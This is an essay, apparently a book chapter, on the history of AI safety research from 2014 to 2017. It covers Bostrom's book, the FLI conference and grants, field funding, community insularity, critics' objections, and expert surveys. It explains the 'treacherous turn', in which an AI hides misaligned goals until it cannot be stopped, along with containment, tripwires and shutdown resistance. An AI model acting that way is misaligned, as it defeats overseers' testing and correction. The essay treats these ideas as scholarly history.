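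The article named four non-profit institutes as the main ones doing serious research on the question. Its authors were not neutral, since they had ties to two of the institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to a Cambridge University notice (Moss, 2014), and Tegmark was also president of the new Future of Life Institute (FLI).

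### Superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. It drew together arguments that he, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had made over the previous decade, including orthogonality and instrumental convergence, in the sober style of an academic press. It also went further than earlier writing on how fast a machine might improve, why tests might not reveal its goals, and what its makers could do to control it.

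Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction,

dI/dt = O / R.

In Bostrom's formula, a system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it (O) divided by how hard it is to improve (R), which he called recalcitrance. Once the system does most of this work itself, O rises with I. A system at level 100 might gain 10 points in a month. At level 200 it supplies twice the effort, so it gains 20 if R has stayed the same. If the remaining improvements are twice as hard to find, it gains only 10 again, and there is no intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought a fast rise more likely than a slow one, but the formula can't show whether he was right, because the answer depends on R, which nobody had measured.

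His second contribution was the "treacherous turn". An AI with the wrong goals may behave well while it is weak, because its makers would correct it if it misbehaved, and act on its real goals only once nobody can stop it. Shulman's 2010 comparison of fighting and cooperating had already pointed toward this idea. If a safe system and a treacherous one would both be certain to pass a test, the makers cannot learn from a pass which one they have. But the argument requires a system that is already good at concealment when it first tries it. A system that tried earlier and did it badly would give its makers the warning they needed, much as Amodei had argued in 2013.

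Bostrom divided methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do, such as confining it or setting tripwires, and those that shape its goals. He considered the first group useful only temporarily. In the second group, developers could specify the goals directly, limit their scope, start from a system whose motives were already acceptable, or have the AI work out what people would want on reflection. He described ways each could fail, which gave later researchers a list of problems to work on.

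The book sold far better than most books of its kind. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it. Many AI researchers disliked the book and dismissed it as philosophy. Russell's support helped less than one might expect. Deep learning researchers in Montreal, where Krueger was studying, wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the kind that their own methods were replacing.

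### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the aim as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. The organisers kept the meeting private until it was over, invited no journalists and did not let anyone share a speaker's remarks without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, the guests included Musk, all three founders of DeepMind and Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI.

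The meeting produced an open letter that over 8,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* includes the letter's text and the names of its best-known signatories. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed, along with Horvitz and Selman, whose panel had been sceptical about loss of control six years earlier. Yudkowsky, Soares, Omohundro, Christiano and Steinhardt also signed.

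People who disagreed so much could all sign the letter because it committed them to very little. It says that AI is making steady progress, that its effects on society will probably grow, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. A year earlier Steinhardt had advised MIRI to start from claims that nobody disputed, and the letter shows how well this could work. The drawback was that nobody could tell from a signature whether the signer feared a machine takeover or wanted more reliable cars.

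### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter came with a longer document that listed research topics. Russell, Dewey (then at the Future of Humanity Institute) and Tegmark published it in AAAI's magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It begins with economics, law and ethics, covering subjects such as unemployment, autonomous weapons and who should pay when a self-driving car crashes. It then sorts the technical work under four headings and goes through them twice, once for the near future and once for AI that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

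| Heading | Question | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that the core of an operating system will not crash | Proving something about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that exploits its instructions | A machine that infers people's values from their behaviour |
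| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Spotting intruders and malicious software | A "container" for an AI that may have harmful goals |
| Control | I built it wrong, so can I fix it? | Passing control of a car from the computer to the driver | A system that does not resist shutdown |

The most useful idea in the document is the difference between verification and validity. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is flawless, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner is an example of a wrong ψ. Its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its own container. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, the robot can collect it, then dump it and collect it again ten more times. It has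 then cleaned up 1,100 grams, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first round. The designers should have asked for a clean floor, but they could not have learned this from a theorem, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against.

φ causes trouble too. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose rules its programmers know completely, but a robot works in surroundings that its designers know only in part. Learning systems are harder still. Russell and colleagues noted that the available guarantees for them mostly covered unrealistically simple cases, and needed enormous amounts of data even then.

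Much of the paper's long-term half drew on work from the small community outside mainstream AI. It cites Bostrom's book for its discussion of systems that manipulate their own reward signals, containers for AI systems and goals of limited scope, and it cites MIRI's papers on corrigibility, decision theory and self-modification. The paper put MIRI's problems in a respectable magazine alongside problems in car safety, and presented them as later, harder versions of the same four questions.

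To justify funding this research early, Russell and colleagues compared it to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire, and a non-negligible chance of human-level AI was likewise reason enough to fund the research. Few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, they argued, given how badly experts had done at ruling things out. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The comparison is weaker than it looks because insurance pays out whenever the house burns down, while early research helps only if it still applies to the systems people eventually build. Open Philanthropy's advisers would soon doubt that MIRI's work would apply.

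Some critics called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues rejected the label and replied that AI researchers have a duty to make sure their work does good.

### Musk's ten million dollars

Within two weeks of the conference, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. FLI received nearly 300 applications for grants. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects through the first AI safety grant programme open to researchers anywhere.

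The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom. MIRI received $250,000 for work on aligning superintelligent systems. Russell's project was about machines that learn what people value. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on faster verification of software that controls physical machines, and one at the University of Michigan studied the dangers that AI traders could pose to financial markets. The 37 projects don't divide cleanly into work on powerful AI and work on ordinary reliability, because many served both. A method for inferring people's preferences, for example, would be useful in a household robot and essential in a superintelligence. Most of the projects made sense whether or not superintelligence was coming.

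Open Philanthropy entered the field by adding $1.2 million to this programme, after following FLI's selection and finding more good proposals than the budget could cover. Karnofsky, who had declined three years earlier to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors, was now directing money to the same cause. He had also hired Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI.

In August 2015 Muehlhauser interviewed Steinhardt about security research that might need decades of work before advanced AI arrived. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) describes the limits of verification, the first of Russell's four headings. Computer scientists could so far verify only simple requirements, such as that a number stays within a certain range. Attackers could get around even these through "side channels", physical effects that the proof leaves out, such as the time a calculation takes.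 Steinhardt thought too few people were studying how to state complicated real-world requirements formally, and expected more to do so if somebody built better tools.

### Montreal, December 2015

By the end of 2015, machine learning researchers were in high spirits. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, went to NIPS, the field's leading conference, in Montreal. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), she reported that almost 4,000 people came, nearly twice as many as the year before, although the programme had only about 400 papers. It reminded her of Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. She arrived at one workshop half an hour early to get a place on the floor. The speaker there showed videos from that summer of robots falling over as they tried to open doors, then videos of his own robots opening a door and screwing the cap on a bottle.

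Krakovna had helped to organise a symposium at the conference about the effects of machine learning on society. Shane Legg of DeepMind said there that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized", since the danger was less imminent than the newspapers suggested but the research problems deserved much more work. He recommended studying how to keep a system's goals stable, how to interrupt it and how to contain it. He also recommended turning the thought experiments in *Superintelligence* into formal problems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, thought human-level AI was too remote to work on, but was glad that somebody was working on it.

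Participants at the symposium also disagreed about interpretability. LeCun thought its main benefit was to make systems more robust, and that better learning methods would do this anyway. Percy Liang of Stanford replied that people outside the field needed explanations of what these systems were doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition of interpretability before anyone drew conclusions.

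Conn (2015) reviewed the year for FLI in *The AI Wars*. By her account, few AI researchers had worried about safety in January, but by December most accepted that somebody should study it, though many still weren't worried themselves. Speakers at a symposium on AI and society mainly disagreed about when to start. FLI had an incentive to see the year as a success, and the people at the symposium were not typical of the 4,000 attending the conference. Still, researchers did become more polite about the subject. When Krueger told strangers at conferences around this time that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "that's cool" and describe their own research.

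### New organisations

OpenAI announced its founding during the same conference. Musk, the investor Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to the new non-profit laboratory, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, led its research. Its founders argued that breakthroughs in AI would be safer if a non-profit controlled them rather than a few corporations, and they planned to publish their work openly. Krakovna approved of open publication for the near future but doubted it would be wise close to human-level AI. An OpenAI researcher had already told an interviewer that the laboratory need not share everything, and that "in that sense the name of the company is a misnomer".

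OpenAI was an unusual response to a dangerous technology because it set out to build that technology. Its donors eventually contributed only about $130 million, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise the rest of the money it needed.

Universities moved more slowly. At Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. A $15 million grant in 2015 paid for a sister institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates its opening to October 2016, two months after Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre about $5.6 million. Students could now write a doctorate on aligning powerful AI under a famous professor, without joining MIRI or doing the work in their spare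 time.

### How much money and how many people

The best estimates of spending come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar.

| Year | Spending | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | MIRI grew, and researchers in industry made a start |
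| 2016 | $6.6 million | FLI's grantees began work, and DeepMind hired |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres |

Farquhar counted only work explicitly aimed at reducing existential risk from superintelligence. His figures therefore exclude nearly all research on adversarial examples and verification, some of which may have been just as useful. For companies, he had to guess how much of their time individual researchers spent on safety, and he multiplied this by $300,000 a year. A poorly paid researcher who moved from a charity to OpenAI would thus add about ten times as much to the total, while perhaps doing the same work. Several people made such moves in 2016, so the field probably grew less than the estimated spending did.

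He called the forecast for 2017 "a very loose guess", and it was soon out of date. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year. That was almost as much as the forecast for the entire field, although OpenAI did not spend it on safety alone.

At the end of 2016, Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI and the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at DeepMind, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about one each. That makes a total of between 11 and 14 technical researchers. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rough figure of 100 from the same year must include many others, such as FLI's academic grantees and people who worked on strategy.

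For 2025, EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance and policy. The count covers only organisations that call their work "AI safety", so it misses people doing similar research under other names. Spending has also grown. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into the area between January 2024 and late 2025, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. That is roughly $100 million a year from a single donor, ten times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field in 2017.

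### A close community

The field was small and depended on a few donors, so it was bound to be close-knit. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) call it an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four things that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers, and prize competitions.

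They illustrate how these work together with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides on a career in reducing the risks of AI. This leads to a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads papers on making such models safer that other members have posted on the same forums. At each step, the same community raises the question, supplies the answers, and includes most of the people who judge them.

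Several of these institutions date from the years just after the first grants. Timelines Wiki dates the start of the AI Alignment Prize to late 2017, and the launch of the Alignment Forum and of Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students to 2018. They gave researchers funding and a place to publish when few journals or public agencies were interested in the subject. But whoever sets a prize question also decides what counts as a good answer, and young researchers with only two or three possible funders have a strong reason to adopt the funders' assumptions.

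Ahmed and colleagues worry that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused in this community, just as it has gained influence over companies and governments. Much of their evidence concerns the period after 2020, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried briefly gave the field large sums of money. The paper also appeared in a journal issue about AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors saw computer science as constrained by the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists. The paper's description of how the community works is still convincing, but it does not show that the community's beliefs about AI are false, which would take an argument about AI.

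People inside the field make the same complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers what mistakes their community had made, and their answers included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. Personal ties could be very close. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Amodei and Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

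In such a community, errors can survive because friends check each other's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but even at the upper end of the statistical margin, only 28% of papers would have such a check.

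The community was isolated only partly by choice. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

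## 2014 to 2017: why most AI researchers thought the work premature

Most academics who thought alignment was fringe never published their reasons. A few prominent researchers did, mostly in interviews, short essays and social media posts, after newspapers covered *Superintelligence* and the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Some thought the argument for danger was wrong. Others thought advanced AI might well become dangerous, but that nobody could do useful research on the danger yet. These objections need different answers, because proving that superintelligence will be dangerous would not show that anyone in 2015 could do something about it.

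### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted objection came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu. When a journalist asked him in 2015 about Musk's and Hawking's fears, Ng replied that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, and that it would sound heartless not to care, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

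Ng had technical reasons for thinking the danger remote. In his Quora answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label the examples, as they did for ImageNet. The supply of labelled data therefore limits what such systems can learn. He also told Splinter that translation programs had processed nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would require ideas nobody had yet.

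This was good evidence that AI in 2015 was far from human level, but it gave little indication of when AI would reach that level. Ng himself wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but none of them could predict when it would come. If so, nobody could be sure it was hundreds of years away.

Andrew Ng never said that the danger was impossible. In March 2016, the day after AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol, he repeated at a conference in San Francisco his comparison of fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng did not mind if people set up a committee to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it".

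Bostrom and his allies replied that they had never claimed powerful AI was close. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) points out that many people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, including Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists. They wanted to start early because they thought the safety problem would take several decades to solve. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) makes the same case and compares the effort with managing climate change.

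Russell answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He objected that nobody was spending billions to overcrowd Mars, whereas companies and governments were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He wrote that a fairer comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars without any thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

To illustrate the argument from lead time, suppose that preparation takes 30 years, starting in 2015 and ending in 2045. In a survey that Bostrom helped to run, the most-cited AI scientists typically gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If they were right, the chance that it arrives before preparation is finished is between 10% and 50%, which is too high to ignore.

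But this calculation counts a year of research in 2015 as equal to a year of research in 2040. Karnofsky had already argued in 2013 that the best work would come later, from people who could experiment on advanced systems. If those people could do in five years what would take 30 years without such systems, waiting would do very little harm, as long as the first useful test systems arrived at least five years before the first dangerous ones. So even if the two sides agreed on when both kinds of system would arrive, they could still disagree about whether to start safety research now.

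### Brakes for an unknown engine

Other critics doubted that anyone could make a technology safe before knowing what it was. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, explains how little existing machines understood. Brooks thought the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by a company he had co-founded, might have more intention than any other robot in the world. It avoids stairs, and when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles until the noise stops. But it does not know that people exist, or that they have anything to do with the dirt. An image classifier can pick out cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

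Brooks did not expect faster computers to close this gap. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before anyone made one land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Computing power helped, but engineers first had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks thought that an AI capable of malice would need many harder discoveries, probably over centuries. With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years, and worrying about evil AI in the meantime was "an immense waste of time". (In 2018 he gave 2200 as his guess for human-level AI in Packt Publishing's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews by Martin Ford. The inventor Ray Kurzweil guessed 2029.)

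Brooks also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and that predictions tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. He was probably right, but if so, his own estimate of centuries was also a guess.

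Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, wrote in a Facebook post that any danger of an AI takeover was at least a few decades off and would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He also suggested that if anyone built a malevolent general AI, someone else could build a specialised one just to destroy it. LeCun marked the post as not really serious, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reproduces it in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, assumed that only the suggestion about a specialised AI was a joke.

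LeCun's comparison can be extended. Engineers design brakes for a car whose weight and speed they know, so a brake designer has very little to do before anyone has built an engine. Ng had said much the same about evil AI, which he thought was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". A commenter on LessWrong, in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"), pointed out that not knowing how to work on a problem is a separate objection from the problem being far away. Ng did not see a fruitful open problem, so the natural way to answer him was to identify one.

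Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google since arguing with Yudkowsky in 2013. In a podcast interview (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), he said that a speech recogniser trained on Americans talking in quiet surroundings could do almost as well as a person, then fail terribly on accents or background noise. He expected such failures to matter more as AI began to control physical equipment. He found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking, but wanted researchers to stick, for the time being, to systems that existed or would exist within a few years. He and five colleagues had published a list of such problems in June 2016.

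Amodei agreed with the critics that safety research should stay close to real machines, but he thought researchers could already learn about safety from the machines of 2016. This answered Ng's objection, but it did not defend MIRI's mathematical work, which did not describe any machine that anyone could build.

### No wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the argument for danger was mistaken, regardless of when advanced AI might arrive. In a comment that MIRI quoted in 2014, he accused people who feared AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, despots want power because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and nobody has to put such motives into a computer.

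Pinker repeated the argument the next year in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes its further suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines" and solve problems without any desire to dominate. LeCun agreed with the main point, telling Axios that fears of a machine takeover assume computers will have human failings such as greed. He made the case again in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), arguing that AI did not evolve and so has no survival instinct.

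MIRI replied that Pinker had just endorsed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and that instrumental convergence requires no hostility. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could still use people's resources to do it.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained the danger without mentioning motives. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that one of these may be something people care about.

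A hypothetical program plans production at a factory that makes 500 tonnes of paper a day. Every 1,000 litres of water it takes from the nearby river adds one kilogram to the output. If the river carries ten million litres a day, the program takes all of it to gain ten tonnes of paper, or 2%, because its objective counts only paper. It would do the same for an even smaller gain. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp, who gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want.

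A factory manager would notice the dry riverbed and correct the program, and LeCun would have called this ordinary engineering. Russell worried about systems with such wide effects that people could not undo the first mistake. LeCun and Russell therefore disagreed mainly about whether people would be able to correct a mistake after it happened, as Yudkowsky and Amodei had in 2013.

Pinker's argument works well against the robots in films, but Bostrom had not written about those. It also suggests a better objection. If intelligence is separate from having goals, a highly intelligent machine might have no goals, or none beyond the task in front of it. Brooks made a similar point when he wrote that deep learning does not give a machine any "intent" or overarching goal. The machine that calculates pi is dangerous because somebody gave it a goal without limits. In 2014 nobody could say whether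 the people who built powerful AI would give it such a goal.

### Present harm and the split with AI ethics

In June 2016 the *New York Times* published "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", an article by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI. Crawford wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this hand-wringing and said it distracted from problems that already existed.

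Crawford's examples were all real products. Google's photo app had labelled black people as gorillas. ProPublica reported that software American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk at twice the rate of white defendants. Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than it showed men. Crawford attributed such failures partly to the data and partly to the people who built the systems, who were mostly white men and did not notice what they had left out. She suspected that the same lack of diversity had determined which dangers got attention. The loudest voices on superintelligence, she argued, were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might well be a machine that could outrank them, while people who already faced discrimination had more immediate worries.

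The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made a related complaint in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He imagined cheap drones that could kill people, and argued that the drones would be the problem whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out. He called talk of algorithms taking over "a massive misdirection" from the difficult politics of controlling the drones. He also thought that the idea of AI as an independent being hid the people who did its work. Translation programs depended on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who received nothing for them. Ng was more worried about unemployment, and complained that fear of killer AI was already making leaders "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

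Crawford's objection was hard to sustain as a claim about money. Farquhar estimated that the world spent $6.6 million in 2016 on reducing existential risk from superintelligence, much of it from donors who had chosen that cause. MIRI noted that thousands of people were working on climate change and only a handful on the safety of advanced AI. The objection was more plausible as a claim about attention, because newspapers have limited space on the front page, and a government adviser who has just heard about superintelligence may have less patience for hearing about a faulty court algorithm. It is strongest as a point about who gets to decide which risks are serious, and the small, closely connected group that funded and ran the field had no good answer to that.

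It was also odd that the two groups drifted apart, since they were often studying the same failures. In the podcast with Conn, Amodei said the gorilla label was one of the things that had drawn him to AI safety. He saw it as a system doing harm because it lacked context and had poor training data, while Crawford saw it as the product of an industry that had not thought about black customers. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different remedies, with Amodei's leading to better machine learning methods and Crawford's to different people in charge and outside scrutiny of companies.

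Conn saw the same overlap that summer at four AI symposia that the White House organised with universities. Crawford co-chaired one of the symposia. Speakers repeatedly insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues, and did not want to think about superintelligence. But their own research was on control, transparency and bias, which also matter for more advanced systems. The split continued, however. In 2017 Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI, and in early 2018 researchers on fairness and accountability held the first edition of their own conference. People who worked on powerful AI mostly went to different meetings, had different donors and read different papers.

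### The memory of AI winters

AI had twice gone through a "winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed because researchers had promised too much. The first followed a scathing report to the British government in 1973, and the second came in the late 1980s. Lanier described the cycle as overpromising, then disappointment, then failed companies and ruined careers. He blamed the myth that researchers are creating a superior form of life, and thought people like Musk and Hawking were alarmed by the same myth.

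LeCun had a similar worry about public opinion. A commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* summarized one of LeCun's talks. According to the summary, he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near. Until then, he wanted people to discuss them but not act, partly because he thought the public already overestimated the risk.

Some people who entered the field in those years thought that fear of another AI winter explained researchers' doubts about safety work more than the published arguments did. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation between the company's founders released years later, one founder recalls coming to AI from physics and finding researchers "psychologically damaged by the AI winter", who seemed to feel that ambitious ideas were forbidden. Another remembers that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say". This affected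 safety too, because people had to believe very powerful AI was possible before they could worry about it.

The founders distinguish caution about the harm an invention might do from the caution of scientists who think it arrogant to believe the invention will work at all. They compare this to physics in 1939, when Leo Szilard worried about an atomic bomb and Enrico Fermi resisted the idea as far-fetched. In their account, AI researchers in the 2010s had plenty of caution about predicting success and very little about harm.

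This account of the mood is plausible and fits what Conn saw at the White House symposia. But the founders committed their careers to powerful AI and succeeded, so they have reason to remember the doubters as timid. The mood of a field also doesn't show that its arguments are bad. Ng's point about translation programs depends on how people and machines learn, so it would be just as strong or weak if there had never been an AI winter.

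### What the experts expected

Both sides cited surveys to show that other experts agreed with them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports in full the survey that Bostrom quoted in *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 of them, or 31%, replied. The two asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". They also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

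| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
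| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

The overall figures became famous, but they depend heavily on who replied. More than two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The largest group had attended meetings on building human-level AI, and it was the only group with a median as early as 2040. Its members put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

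People who thought the idea confused may also have declined to answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused, saying that even asking such questions was "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out whether people who had not replied thought differently, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected AI later, but three answers are too few to be sure.

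Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom concluded from their survey of AI experts that superintelligence was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this was reason enough to study it "before it is too late". MIRI used the same survey to present itself as moderate, pointing out that its own staff expected human-level AI later than the most-cited scientists did.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In 2016 he polled the fellows of AAAI, a group of distinguished AI researchers, asking them one question about when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the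 poll in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Other outlets, such as BioEdge, contrasted it with Bostrom's warnings.

Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the 29 most-cited authors who replied (at least 15 people) saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. The two surveys also agreed about dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents expected to wait over 25 years for even a 50% chance of human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as fairly have been that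 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that by his reasoning people should also ignore climate change, because its worst effects are decades away.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that time would tell on the rest of the criticism. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because people who tell a poll that a danger is distant may still think it is real.

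### Wrong or too early?

The best survey of the decade separated these questions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016 without mentioning the subject in the invitation, offered them money, and got 352 replies, or 21%. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondents' average forecast was a 10% chance of this within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

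These dates were weak support for any view of how much time was left, because they moved by decades with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which should happen at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence. The average forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years. Answers also changed when researchers had to give a probability for a fixed year instead of a year for a fixed probability. Forecasts differed by region too. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74.

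To ask about safety, Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument that a highly capable system may do great harm by pursuing the wrong objective. They asked whether the argument pointed to an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem now, compared with other problems in the field.

| Is it an important problem? | Share | Is it valuable to work on now? | Share |
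|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less than other problems | 22% |
| Not an important one | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As much | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Among machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016, 70% thought Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than other research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% must have held both views, since the two figures add up to 133%. Only 30% dismissed the problem as unreal or unimportant, so more researchers thought the work premature than thought Russell was wrong.

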